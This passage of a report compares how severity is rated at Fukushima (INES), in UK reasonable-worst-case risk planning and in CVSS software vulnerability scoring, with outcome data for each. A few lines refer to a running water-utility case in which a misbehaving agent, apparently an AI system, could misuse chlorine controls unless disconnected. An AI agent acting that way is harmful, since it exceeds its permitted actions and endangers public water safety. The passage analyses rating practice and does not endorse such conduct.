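| 15 March, about 11:00 | Stay indoors from 20 to 30 km | 4 |
| 11 April | Plan to evacuate contaminated areas beyond 20 km | 5 |

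The order to leave the 20 km zone, where about 78,000 people lived, came six days before the Level 5 rating and 31 days before the Level 7 rating, so the late rating did not delay that order.

It is harder to say whether an earlier high rating would have helped people further out. The 11 April plan covered places where people might receive more than 20 millisieverts within a year. *Japan ups Fukushima nuke crisis severity to 7, same as Chernobyl* (Kyodo News, 2011) reported a preliminary NSC calculation that put the cumulative dose at nearly 50 millisieverts in parts of the ring where people had been told to stay indoors. Most of the radioactive material had escaped almost four weeks before the plan. A Level 6 or 7 rating in March might have led someone to ask sooner whether a 20 km evacuation zone was enough. It is equally possible that officials needed measurements on the ground to choose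 which villages to evacuate, and would have acted no earlier whatever the rating.

The public was certainly misinformed, first that the accident was milder than it was and then that it was getting worse. At Level 4 the IAEA expects no protective action beyond local food controls, yet on the evening NISA chose that level the government was evacuating a zone 40 km across. When the rating rose two levels on 12 April, the plant was calmer than it had been for weeks. The release had fallen to between 0.1 and 1 TBq per hour, from a peak that the NSC put at up to 10,000, according to a news report reposted by the blog Desdemona Despair. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan, the country's professional body for nuclear scientists, felt it had to explain in its *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident* that nothing at the plant had changed. On the day of the upgrade,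 a TEPCO manager added to the confusion by telling reporters that the release equalled or exceeded Chernobyl's, although NISA had just put it at a tenth of Chernobyl's.

### The IAEA's verdict

Denis Flory, then the IAEA's deputy director-general for nuclear safety, told a conference in Madrid in May 2012 that INES had not played its part as a communications tool during the accident, and he announced new guidance on using the scale in severe accidents (Dalton, 2012, *INES 'Did Not Play Its Part' In Fukushima-Daiichi Communications*). He also said the agency's role had changed. Before the accident it could only relay what a member state told it, but an action plan that its members endorsed in September 2011 gave it a mandate to analyse the information and offer a prognosis. It could now describe where an accident might be heading without waiting for the country concerned to change the accident's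 rating.

In its 2014 guidance, the IAEA acknowledged that international work on INES had concentrated on how to rate events and neglected how to use the ratings. The guidance advised giving the best judgement of the final outcome. Following that advice in 2011 would probably have produced a 6 or a 7 by mid-March, though NISA could have argued that its best judgement was still a 5. The IAEA kept the existing separation between rating and response.

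Japan has also been slow to settle the final rating, which the IAEA recommends doing within six months as good practice. METI's notice said an official level would follow once investigators had found the causes and confirmed measures to prevent a recurrence. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's page *The International Nuclear Event Scale* describes the same practice of settling a final rating later and explaining any difference from the provisional one. Yet *Nuclear Disaster* (2013), from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, still calls Level 7 provisional in a text updated in March 2021, ten years after the accident.

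### The case for waiting

The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the US nuclear industry, has argued to the NRC against reporting events based on preliminary information. It warned that an early rating could do a power company unwarranted harm, said that the public should receive accurate and consistent figures, and asked that companies be allowed to comment before the NRC reported a rating. The industry has an obvious interest in avoiding ratings that are too high. But the worry about credibility is reasonable, because people who have watched a regulator withdraw one alarming rating may discount the next.

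A rating that waits for evidence should also change less often and be easier to compare with others. NISA based its Level 7 rating on a published calculation that anyone could compare with the figures for Chernobyl. The French authority and the American institute had incomplete information about another country's reactors, and they reached different ratings.

Waiting did not produce a stable rating at Fukushima. NISA changed the rating for unit 1 three times, and the last change was the largest and came after the longest gap. NISA also did not need four weeks to reach a level that could survive revision. The estimates were so far above the boundary that a very crude one would have been enough, as the doubling of the estimate in June confirmed. Comparability matters most for the permanent record, and a provisional level can be corrected before it enters that record. On these points the defence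 of NISA's timing is weak, even though the general argument for waiting is sound.

The best evidence for waiting comes from the other plant, Fukushima Daini. On 12 March three of its reactors were also at Level 3, and the government had declared an emergency there and evacuated everyone within 10 km. The water meant to absorb the reactors' heat had passed 100 degrees Celsius. Workers then replaced the motors of damaged seawater pumps and laid temporary cables, and all three reactors were in cold shutdown by the morning of 15 March. Their ratings stayed at 3. A rater who had put them at 6 or 7 would have had to lower the ratings within three days, in the same week that the Daiichi rating needed to go up. A careful rater might have distinguished the two plants because Daini had kept one outside power line, but that difference would have been easy to miss in the first hours.

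Of the six reactors that NISA rated first, Level 3 proved far too low for three and correct for the other three. The French and American raters chose better than NISA at Daiichi, but that is one accident, remembered because it went badly, and it doesn't show how often the same raters would have raised a false alarm. The conditions were also unusual, because the earthquake had destroyed power lines, roads and communications across the region and three reactors failed at once. The rating might come much sooner after an accident at a single reactor with working monitors. Only Fukushima and Chernobyl have been rated Level 7, which is too few accidents to estimate a typical delay at that level.

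## How is a UK reasonable worst case built, and how well has it held?

Unlike NISA, which rated Fukushima on what it knew had already happened, emergency planners in the UK rate events that haven't happened yet. For each serious risk to the country, officials write a reasonable worst case and judge how likely it is and how much harm it would do. The result, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), is classified, but the government publishes an edited version for businesses, charities and local emergency services. The latest public version, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July and covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios.

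The Cabinet Office press release *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* describes the register as a planning tool, not intended as a prediction. It helps people decide in advance how many hospital beds, water tankers or trained vets they might need. British officials have also extended the method to events already under way, as Piet does, first in the 2009 influenza pandemic and then during COVID-19. They published figures both times, so the worst cases can be compared with what followed.

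### Who writes a scenario

Each risk in the NSRA has an owner, usually a government department, which writes and scores the scenario. The Department of Health and Social Care owns the pandemic risk, according to an NSRA page released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The inquiry has also released an older internal guide to the method, written when the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat ran the assessment. In it, the secretariat asks owners for a "challenging yet plausible" version of their risk, supported by evidence such as intelligence reports, data sets or past events.

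The owner then consults its chief scientific adviser, other departments, the intelligence agencies, industry and academics. Expert groups on subjects such as cyber attacks, the economy and public behaviour review the risks that affect several departments. Once everyone has agreed on the scenario, the secretariat sends the owner a spreadsheet of questions about its consequences, converts the answers into scores, and challenges any that look wrong.

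Officials set the scenario before they estimate its likelihood. In the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which applies a similar method to health hazards, assessors draft the scenario, then judge how likely it is to occur within five years and how it would affect people's health.

The secretariat uses a worst case throughout mainly so that risks can be compared. If one department described a mild flood and another a severe cyber attack, a table comparing the two would mostly reflect which department was more pessimistic. A shared instruction reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because departments may still disagree about what is plausible.

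Departments that own a risk also have a stake in how severe its scenario is, because a harsher one gives them more to prepare for and pay for. In *Scientific Advice and Evidence in Emergencies* (2011), the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee worried that officials chose worst cases partly by how much spending on preparation would seem reasonable, rather than only by how bad things could realistically get.

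### How implausible versions drop out

The older guide uses a numerical test to decide which risks enter the assessment. In general, there must be evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that the event will occur in the next year. For an attack, owners can instead show credible evidence that someone has the intent and capability to carry it out, and that the country is vulnerable to it. Officials set aside risks that fail the test and may reconsider them later. They also set aside a risk if its impact would not challenge central government, or if it closely resembles another, more likely risk.

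The threshold is very low. A yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 is about 0.005% over five years, a fortieth of the 0.2% that separates the lowest likelihood score from the next. The guide also mistakenly gives the threshold as 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million, a hundred times smaller than the 1 in 100,000 printed beside it.

No such number applies to the choice of scenario within a risk. An owner who includes a severe flood in the assessment must still decide how severe it should be, and the instruction to leave out highly unlikely variations gives no cut-off. One department might stop at the worst flood in fifty and another at the worst in a thousand, and both could call the result reasonable. Expert reviewers can object, but their only criterion is also the word "plausible".

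A reasonable worst case can be milder than something that has already happened. In the 2001 outbreak of foot and mouth disease, the authorities culled more than 6 million animals. The scenario in the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) involves about 1.9 million. Officials explain that controls on moving livestock have improved since 2001, so they no longer plan for a repeat on that scale. Their pandemic scenario is also a reasonable worst case, but it makes no such allowance for the country's defences. It assumes an "unmitigated" disease, meaning that neither government measures nor changes in people's behaviour slow it.

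This matters when applying the method to an incident. In the water case, Piet reaches a 5 by assuming that nobody disconnects the agent before someone misuses the chlorine controls. If he assumed the utilities would respond within a day, his worst case might be a 3 or a 4.

### How officials score it

Officials score likelihood and impact separately, each from 1 to 5. The table gives the bands for likelihood and for two examples of impact, deaths and economic cost.

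| Score | Chance of the scenario occurring | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), departments use data, models and expert analysis to estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the target's vulnerability, and look only two years ahead because these threats can change quickly.

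In the 2026 guide, officials describe a likelihood of 5–25% as "High", while British intelligence analysts call the same range "highly unlikely" on their probability yardstick. Both labels are defensible, since all the risks in the register are fairly improbable and a risk in this range is high by comparison. But a newspaper reader who saw "high likelihood" beside a catastrophe would probably not guess that it means at most a one in four chance.

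The two time windows also distort comparisons. Suppose an accident and an attack each have a 2% chance in any given year. The accident has about a 10% chance over five years, which scores 4, while the attack has about a 4% chance over two years, which scores 3. The Cabinet Office presents the two kinds of score as comparable, but they are comparable only if the reader takes the different windows into account.

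Each likelihood score applies to a specific scenario, so an owner who changes the scenario changes both the likelihood and impact scores. The register's entry on poor air quality describes a 30-day pollution episode, and officials note that a 22-day episode would be more likely and do less damage. Either could have been the main scenario. Choosing the longer one moves the same hazard towards higher impact and lower likelihood.

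Officials score impact from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. They then combine the scores into one. In its 2026 guide, the UK government describes the overall impact as driven by the most severe consequences. This is closer to INES, where the highest of the three areas decides the level.

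Officials also rate their confidence in each score, based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions made and outside events that might change the score. On the register's charts, lines extending from each risk's point show the uncertainty, so readers can see which scores are little more than informed guesses.

An impact score can change a lot without any new event. In 2026 the government raised the score for failure of the water supply to 5 (catastrophic), mainly because further analysis suggested that the effects on essential services would be much worse than it had thought. The 2025 matrix appears to have scored the same risk at 1 (minor). Piet's rating depends on the same kind of analysis, which he has to finish by Wednesday evening.

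### A worked example: the next pandemic

The pandemic entry in the 2025 register shows how officials turn assumptions into numbers. In the scenario, half the population falls ill, 4% of those who fall ill need hospital care, and 2.5% of them die. With a population of about 67 million, the sums are:

- people who fall ill: 67 million × 50% = 33.5 million
- people who need hospital treatment: 33.5 million × 4% = 1.34 million
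- deaths: 33.5 million × 2.5% = about 840,000

Officials expect the emergency stage to last at least nine months, in one wave or several. They do not name the pathogen or say how it would spread, although they consider a respiratory disease the most likely.

The assumptions are older than COVID-19. In an internal assessment written before the Department of Health was renamed, officials expected pandemic influenza to make up to half the population ill and kill up to 750,000 people. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has released that page too. If half of a population of 60 million fell ill and 2.5% of them died, there would be exactly 750,000 deaths, so the increase to 840,000 seems to reflect population growth, not a higher estimated death rate. In a later policy paper on pandemic preparedness, the UK government repeats the 840,000 figure but stresses that no two pandemics are the same.

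The pandemic scores 5 for impact, but so would an event that killed 1,001 people. Each step on the deaths scale covers numbers about five times as large as the step below, and the scale stops at 5. If it continued at that rate, 840,000 deaths would score 9. The true toll could be several hundred times smaller than the scenario's and still score 5, so a worst-case score at the top of this scale is very hard to prove wrong.

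The likelihood is harder to accept. Officials put it at 5–25% over five years, or one such pandemic every 18 to 98 years. The scenario would kill 840,000 people, about 1.25% of the population. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed about 228,000 people in Britain, roughly 0.5% of the population, and no pandemic since has come near that share. One explanation is that 840,000 is the toll with no countermeasures, and no country would let a pandemic run unchecked, so the historical record understates what an unmitigated disease would do. Another is that assessors estimated the chance of any serious pandemic and then applied it to this very severe one. The entry does not include the working needed to tell which explanation is correct. If the second is right, the rating breaks the register's rule that the likelihood must be that of the scenario.

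### From a plan to a live event

Officials write a register entry before an incident and can leave it unchanged until the next assessment. Someone rating a live event has to revise the worst case whenever evidence arrives, because findings that rule out some outcomes make others more plausible. The question also changes from how likely a bad pandemic is in the next five years to how bad the current one could still become.

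The rater also has to work out which scenario the event belongs to. The 2025 register has a separate entry for a contained outbreak of a new infectious disease, with up to 2,000 cases in the UK, a death rate of up to 25%, and up to 200,000 contacts to trace. It would kill at most 500 people, against 840,000 in the pandemic scenario. Officials add that if containment failed, a large epidemic or a pandemic would follow. In the first week of a new respiratory virus, a doctor might see the same few patients in either scenario.

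A worst case issued during an incident also reaches people who are deciding what to do that day, and it can affect their behaviour differently from a planning document that few of them open.

### Swine flu in 2009

The first British cases of swine flu, caused by a new influenza virus, appeared in late April 2009. On 16 July Liam Donaldson, England's chief medical officer, presented planning assumptions in which up to 30% of the population would fall ill and between 0.1% and 0.35% of those would die. That gave a range of 19,000 to 65,000 deaths, and the upper figure was the reasonable worst case.

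On 3 September the government cut the worst case to 19,000 deaths. It still assumed that 30% of people would fall ill but lowered the death rate to 0.1%, so the new worst case was the bottom of July's range. On 22 October it cut the figure to 1,000. Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, reported 457 deaths in her independent review, *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (2010). The July worst case was about 140 times that number, the September one about 40 times and the October one about twice.

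Much of the early overestimate arose because doctors facing a new disease notice the patients who become seriously ill and miss many mild cases, so the death rate among known cases is higher than the rate among everyone infected. The gap shrinks as surveys find the mild cases. Many older people also turned out to have some immunity, which protected the group that influenza usually kills. Vaccination began only in late October, too late to account for the difference between 65,000 and 457 deaths.

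Hine judged the overall response proportionate and effective. She criticised ministers for expecting too much of the modellers, who could not produce reliable forecasts in the early weeks because the data did not yet exist. That is a criticism of how people used the figures. Planners who have to order vaccine months ahead need a number in May, however poor the data, but it is a mistake for ministers to treat that number as a forecast.

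In its 2011 report, the Science and Technology Committee asked the government to emphasise the most probable scenario more when speaking to the public. This resembles the IAEA's later advice to publish the best judgement of the final outcome. That emphasis would have helped in 2009, when the likely toll was far below the worst case. But while a pandemic was still growing, the most probable scenario would depend on the same thin data as the worst case.

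Converting the figures to levels makes the error look much smaller. On the register's current scale for deaths, the worst cases of July and September would score 5, and October's would score 4, as do the 457 deaths. So the level was one step too high for three months and then correct, although the number behind it had been wrong by a factor of 140. Dana, counting only confirmed deaths, would have started at 1 and reached 4 only after the 200th death.

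### COVID-19 in 2020

In late February 2020 the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises the government in a crisis, adopted the planning assumption that COVID-19 might infect 80% of the population and kill 1% of those infected, which is more than 500,000 people. Nobody can check this figure against events, because it assumed no countermeasures and the government ordered a national lockdown on 23 March. By the end of June about 55,000 people had died with COVID-19 on their death certificates. The worst case may have been too high, the lockdown may have worked, or both.

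The worst cases for the following winter are a better test because several months of data were already available. In July the Academy of Medical Sciences published *Preparing for a challenging winter 2020/21* (2020) at the request of the government's chief scientific adviser. Its scenario assumed that from September each infected person would infect 1.7 others and that the government would do almost nothing in response. The report estimated 119,900 hospital deaths by June 2021, with a range from 24,500 to 251,000. About two weeks later SAGE agreed its own reasonable worst case, with about 85,000 deaths between July and the following March.

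The epidemic exceeded the SAGE scenario within three months. In mid-October the modellers who advised SAGE estimated that between 43,000 and 74,000 people in England were catching the virus each day. The scenario had 12,000 to 13,000 a day for the whole of October, so the estimate was three to six times as high. The more transmissible Alpha variant does not explain the gap, because it became widespread only in the last weeks of the year.

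From July to March, about 86,000 people in the UK died within 28 days of a positive test, almost exactly the reasonable worst case, and more than 90,000 had COVID-19 on their death certificates. By the second measure, deaths exceeded the worst case even though England had two more lockdowns. They did not exceed the Academy's higher figure. The two bodies had worked from much the same evidence in the same month, but whether the winter exceeded the worst case depends on whose figure is used.

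| Worst case issued | Deaths in the worst case | Deaths that followed | Worst case divided by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2009 | 65,000 | 457 | 142 |
| 3 September 2009 | 19,000 | 457 | 42 |
| 22 October 2009 | 1,000 | 457 | 2.2 |
| Late February 2020, no countermeasures | More than 500,000 | About 55,000 by end of June, with a lockdown | About 9, not a fair test |
| 14 July 2020, Academy of Medical Sciences | 119,900 in hospital | About 87,000 in all settings, September to June | 1.4 |
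| 30 July 2020, SAGE | About 85,000 | 86,000 to more than 90,000, July to March | 0.9 to 1 |

Six figures from two pandemics are too few to establish how often a worst case fails, but they suggest that the method has no fixed bias. In 2009 the worst case was very high while data were scarce and came close to the truth within three months. In 2020 a worst case issued after five months of data roughly matched what happened. A scenario that leaves out only highly unlikely variations should rarely be matched or exceeded, so the SAGE figure was probably too low for its purpose. But chance would also occasionally produce one bad winter, and because nobody had specified how unlikely "highly unlikely" was, we cannot tell whether the scenario was badly drawn or the outcome was bad luck.

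### One scenario for each risk

The pre-pandemic worst case of 750,000 deaths held as an upper limit for COVID-19, which killed well under half that number in the UK. The scenario's weakness was that officials had written it around influenza. They assumed that a plan for influenza would largely serve for any disease that spreads through the air, because such diseases move quickly and leave little time for countermeasures. Stocks of influenza antivirals were of no use against a coronavirus, and the country had little capacity for large-scale testing and tracing.

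Heather Hallett, who chairs the Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in her first report in July 2024 that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. She criticised the reliance on a single scenario for each risk. She also found that officials had concentrated on coping with the consequences of a disease and thought too little about preventing its spread. They had also paid too little attention, she found, to how risks combine, to long-term problems, and to the people most vulnerable in an emergency. She recommended that the UK's governments move away from single reasonable worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios, including how to prevent or limit each emergency.

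The argument for a single scenario is that a country prepared for the worst version can handle the milder ones, which is true when the versions differ only in size. Hospitals with enough beds for a very bad influenza season have enough for an ordinary one. The argument fails when the versions differ in kind, as influenza and a coronavirus did, or as a password thief and a misbehaving agent do in the water case. An engineer who prepared only for the thief would change the passwords and leave the agent running.

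The UK's Royal Academy of Engineering had reached a similar view after the Cabinet Office asked it in January 2021 to review the method behind the 2019 NSRA. Its review, *Building resilience*, recommends considering several scenarios for a risk, because different versions may call for different responses. It cites companies that already do this. The electricity grid operator, for instance, plans with four versions of how Britain's energy supply might develop up to 2050 and compares decisions across all four.

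The reviewers also want decisions to depend more on impact and on how well prepared the country is, and less on likelihood. In the older NSRA, a risk's position on the matrix helped decide whether it got its own plan. Officials expected to plan specifically for risks in the red area and relied on general arrangements for most of the others. A catastrophe rated unlikely could therefore go without its own plan because of a percentage that nobody could estimate well. The opposite worry is that planners who disregard likelihood have no basis for choosing among dozens of catastrophes, and preparation costs money. The reviewers ask for less focus on likelihood rather than none, which leaves room for both concerns.

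The NSRA also scored only single events. The secretariat asked owners to list risks that might share a cause, such as drought and heatwave, and risks that would make each other worse, such as heavy snow during a fuel shortage, but it did not score the combinations. A worst case built for one risk can therefore be too mild when several things go wrong in the same week, as they did at Fukushima.

### What the government changed

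The Academy says that many of its recommendations went into the 2021/22 assessment. Officials now judge the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years, whereas the older guide used two years for every risk. The longer period makes rare events harder to dismiss. The reviewers had also asked officials to reassess risks whenever they change, instead of every two years. Since the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), officials have updated the NSRA continuously, and the increase in the water score is one result. Ministers have also brought in outside experts to examine the classified assessments.

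The government responded to Hallett's report in January 2025 and says in that year's register that it is changing its reasonable worst cases to include multiple, varied scenarios. Unlike editions before 2023, the register no longer assumes that a pandemic would be influenza. Officials now list variations, including a new coronavirus, a new enterovirus and a new sexually transmitted infection, and say they are preparing for five routes of transmission. In the 2026 guide, they add that the share of people who fall ill could be higher or lower than 50%.

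These changes widen what planners think about, but the rating itself has changed less. The 2025 entry still gives only one full set of figures, for a respiratory disease, and no death tolls for the variations. The 2026 matrix still shows the pandemic as a single point. Hallett's criticism about prevention applies directly to that point. Because the scenario assumes that countermeasures do not succeed, a government that doubled its capacity to trace infections, or found a way to produce vaccines in a month, would still have to score the impact of the next pandemic at 5.

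## How much does worst-case scoring inflate levels, and does that do harm?

Two pandemics are too few to show how often a worst-case rating is too high. Software flaws are a much larger sample, with 48,185 published in 2025, according to a count reported by The Stack. People also rate them in both of the ways that Dana and Piet disagree about. Most published flaws get a score for the harm an attacker could do with them, and a US agency separately lists the flaws that attackers are known to have used.

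A software flaw is only a hazard until someone exploits it, whereas the incident at the water utilities had already begun when Piet rated it. Figures from software therefore probably overstate how much worst-case rating would inflate the levels of live incidents. But they cover tens of thousands of cases a year, and both inflation and lag can be measured in the same set of cases.

### How a flaw reaches 9.8

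The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scale from 0 to 10 maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. In the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high and scores of 9.0 or more are critical. In FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, the base score reflects the "reasonable worst case impact" across the places where people run the software. UK planners use almost the same phrase, but unlike CVSS scorers, they attach a likelihood to each worst case.

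In version 3.1, a scorer picks a value for each of seven properties and puts them into two formulas. For a flaw whose effects stay within the faulty component, they are:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 if the loss is serious or total. The other four describe how easy the attack is. AV is 0.85 if the attacker can work over the internet, AC is 0.77 if the attack is simple, PR is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account, and UI is 0.85 if no user has to do anything. A flaw with all of these properties scores:

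- impact: 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87
- exploitability: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
- total: 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8

If the attacker first has to trick a user into clicking something, UI falls to 0.62 and the score to 8.8. Exploitability measures how easy an attack would be, not whether anyone is likely to try it. Missing information can also raise a score, because NVD's stated policy is to score a flaw 10.0 when the vendor gives no details about it.

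FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes the vendor's score as a reasonable worst case in an environment without defences, which users are supposed to refine using information about actual threats and their own systems. Many organisations use the unrefined score anyway. Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025), in *Vulnerability Management Chaining*, describe fixing every vulnerability scored 7.0 or more as current standard practice, and note that the payment card industry's security rules set repair deadlines by CVSS score.

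### How many high scores come to anything

Estimates of the share of flaws scored high or critical vary by source. Zafran, a security company, puts it at about 37% for 2025, down from 48% the year before. CVEFeed's *CVE Metrics* (2025) puts it at about 48% as of 24 December, and SQ Magazine gives 44% for a sample from April 2026. The estimates probably differ in part because several organisations may score the same flaw and some flaws have no score. Zafran also suggests that the shift to CVSS 4.0, which its designers meant to produce lower scores, accounts for some of the fall in its figure.

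Attackers exploit far fewer. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploitation, found that about 1% of the flaws published in 2025 had been exploited by the end of that year. That share will rise, because attackers sometimes start exploiting a flaw years after its publication, but probably not by much. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) searched the evidence held by Luxembourg's national incident-response centre, including several catalogues and Telegram posts, and found signs of exploitation for 3,690 of about 418,000 published flaws from all years, or 0.9%.

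Of every hundred flaws, roughly 40 get a high or critical score and one is known to have been exploited. Security researchers describe this mismatch using precision, the share of flagged flaws that attackers exploit, and coverage, the share of exploited flaws that raters had flagged. Worst-case rating should produce high coverage and low precision.

Shimizu and Hashimoto studied 28,377 flaws published between April 2022 and April 2023, 90 of which security vendors had reported as exploited. Fixing every flaw scored 7.0 or more would have covered 81 of the 90 but required work on about 16,000 flaws, a precision of 0.5%. Newer data give a similar result. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) counts 146 new flaws scored 7.0 or more that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. The security company puts the exploitation rate for such flaws at 0.8%, which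 implies there were about 18,000 of them. Black Kite reports that about 85% of the flaws the US government confirmed as exploited in 2025 scored 7.0 or more, although some of those were older flaws.

Raising the threshold does not solve the problem. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) reconstructed the scores available 30 days after each flaw's publication, to exclude hindsight, and checked which flaws entered the US government's list in the next 180 days. They left out flaws already listed by day 30.

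| Flaws published | Which flaws to fix | Number to fix | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 to April 2023 | Score of 7.0 or more | About 16,000 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 2025 | Score of 7.0 or more | About 18,000 | 0.8% | About 85% |
| March to December 2025 | Score of 9.8 or more | 3,984 | 0.23% | 9 of 40 |
| January to March 2026 | Score of 9.8 or more | 1,603 | 0.31% | 5 of 11 |

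The score has some predictive value. In the 2025 group, a flaw scored 9.8 or more was about twice as likely as the average flaw to enter the list later, and in early 2026 it was about four times as likely. But even at the top of the scale, fewer than 1 in 100 flaws entered the list within the period. Of the 40 flaws in the 2025 group that entered the list, 25 had scored below 9.8 and six had no usable score.

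These percentages depend heavily on what counts as exploitation. Shimizu and Hashimoto cite earlier work by Jacobs and colleagues, who used commercial data on attacks from 2016 to 2022 and found a precision of 3.9% for the same 7.0 threshold, about eight times as high. The commercial sensors would have picked up many attacks that were never publicly reported. The true inflation is therefore smaller than the 2025 figures suggest, but even at 3.9%, about 24 of every 25 high-scoring vulnerabilities had no observed attack.

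### How long confirmation takes

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched the US government's list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, in November 2021. It adds a flaw only if there is "evidence of active exploitation" (CISA, 2025) and a clear remedy, such as a patch. Proof that an attack is possible is not enough. SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* (2026) reports that CISA added 245 flaws in 2025, bringing the total to 1,484. By early November 2026 there were 1,766.

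Published medians for the delay before a flaw enters CISA's catalogue differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Rapid7 gives a median of 5.0 days from publication in 2025, down from 8.5 in 2024, with a mean of 28.5 days. *ThreatLens* (2026), which proposes a way of ranking flaws for weekly review, gives a median of 639 days. Rapid7 looked at newly disclosed flaws with high scores, which CISA either lists quickly or does not list that year. *ThreatLens* also covers old flaws that entered the catalogue years after their publication.

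Neither figure measures lag, because both count from publication and not from the first attack. If attackers first use a flaw two years after its publication and CISA lists it the next day, the delay since publication is two years but the lag is one day. The delay can also be shorter than the lag. A flaw that attackers had used in secret for a year would have a delay of zero if CISA listed it on the day it became public. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 23% of the flaws first reported as exploited in the first half of 2026 were under attack on or before the day of publication.

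Nobody publishes the dates needed to work out the real lag for most flaws. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that for about two-thirds of the flaws they studied, the earliest evidence of exploitation was the date a catalogue listed them. More than a quarter of the dates, 1,041 of 3,756, fell on days when someone had added or imported a large batch, such as the 287 flaws in the first edition of CISA's catalogue. Such a date reflects when someone made the entry more than when an attack began. They also cite an older study by Bilge and Dumitraş, which searched data from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them, for an average of 312 days.

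Confirmation also misses many flaws altogether. VulnCheck runs real but deliberately vulnerable computers to attract attackers. In the first half of 2026, attacks on them used 61 newly exploited flaws, of which CISA had listed only 12. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck identified 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, against CISA's 245, and that its evidence often came days, months or years before CISA's listing. VulnCheck's list is free, but the company sells wider intelligence on flaws and attacks, which gives it a reason to make CISA look slow. CISA also concentrates on software that US federal agencies use. Still, *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026), which is about a different way of ranking flaws, also calls the coverage of CISA's catalogue low, with 1,513 flaws against VulnCheck's 4,599.

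Estimates of how much the catalogue misses vary as widely as estimates of the delay. The catalogue covered 87% of the exploited flaws in Shimizu and Hashimoto's data but only 6% in Jacobs and colleagues' data. The first figure is high partly because vendors and CISA tend to hear about the same attacks. Someone who checks a confirmed-evidence rating against other confirmed reports will probably conclude that it misses little.

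CISA can also be slow to update a flaw's entry after listing it. In 2025 it marked 59 listed flaws as used in ransomware attacks but did not notify anyone of the changes, according to research by the security company GreyNoise described in The Biggish's *CISA silently flagged 59 ransomware bugs in 2025 without alerting defenders* (2026). One of those changes came 1,353 days after CISA first listed the flaw. A confirmed rating can therefore be right that an event happened but out of date about how serious it is.

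### What too many high scores do to the people who use them

A security team that followed the 7.0 threshold in 2025 would have faced about 18,000 urgent flaws, or 50 a day, though no organisation uses all the software affected. Few teams could fix them all, and the scores give little help in choosing among them. When Martinuz and Ceravolo assumed a team could work on the top 5% of flaws in their 2025 group, they had to fill 1,678 of the 1,919 places from 3,743 flaws that all scored exactly 9.8. They broke ties in favour of earlier publication, and the resulting list included 5 of the 40 flaws that later entered the catalogue. No other tie-breaking rule could have included more than 9.

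Inflation does harm here even when a team trusts the scores, because the team cannot tell from them which 9.8 to fix first. The CVSS 3.1 formula has only a few possible values for each property, so thousands of unrelated flaws get the same worst-case score.

Martinuz and Ceravolo compared CVSS with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). EPSS, which FIRST also runs, uses machine learning to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. With the same number of places, EPSS found 16 of the 40 in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 it found 3 of 11 and CVSS found 4, but a different tie-breaking rule could have reversed that order. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), fewer than a fifth of the flaws in CISA's catalogue had ever received an EPSS estimate above 50% before CISA listed them.

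CVE-2025-68613 illustrates how the three kinds of rating can move separately. It became public on 19 December 2025. A week later its worst-case score was 9.9 and its EPSS estimate was 3.5%. By the thirtieth day NVD had scored it lower, at 8.8, and the estimate had risen to 64%. CISA listed it on 11 March 2026, 82 days after publication. A team working only from scores would have lowered the flaw's priority while its estimated chance of exploitation was rising.

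CISA has moved away from relying on worst-case scores, though severity still affects how quickly agencies must fix a flaw. Its 2019 directive gave federal agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws in systems connected to the internet and 30 days to fix high ones. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) announced a new directive that tells agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off the others. It replaces the 2019 directive and the one that created the catalogue. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* reports that agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws and must also check for signs of a break-in, while some low-risk flaws can wait until a system's next major upgrade. According to VulnCheck, the factors that put a flaw in the fastest group are evidence of exploitation, whether attackers can automate the attack, the technical impact and exposure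 to the internet.

### Tornado warnings and the people who ignore them

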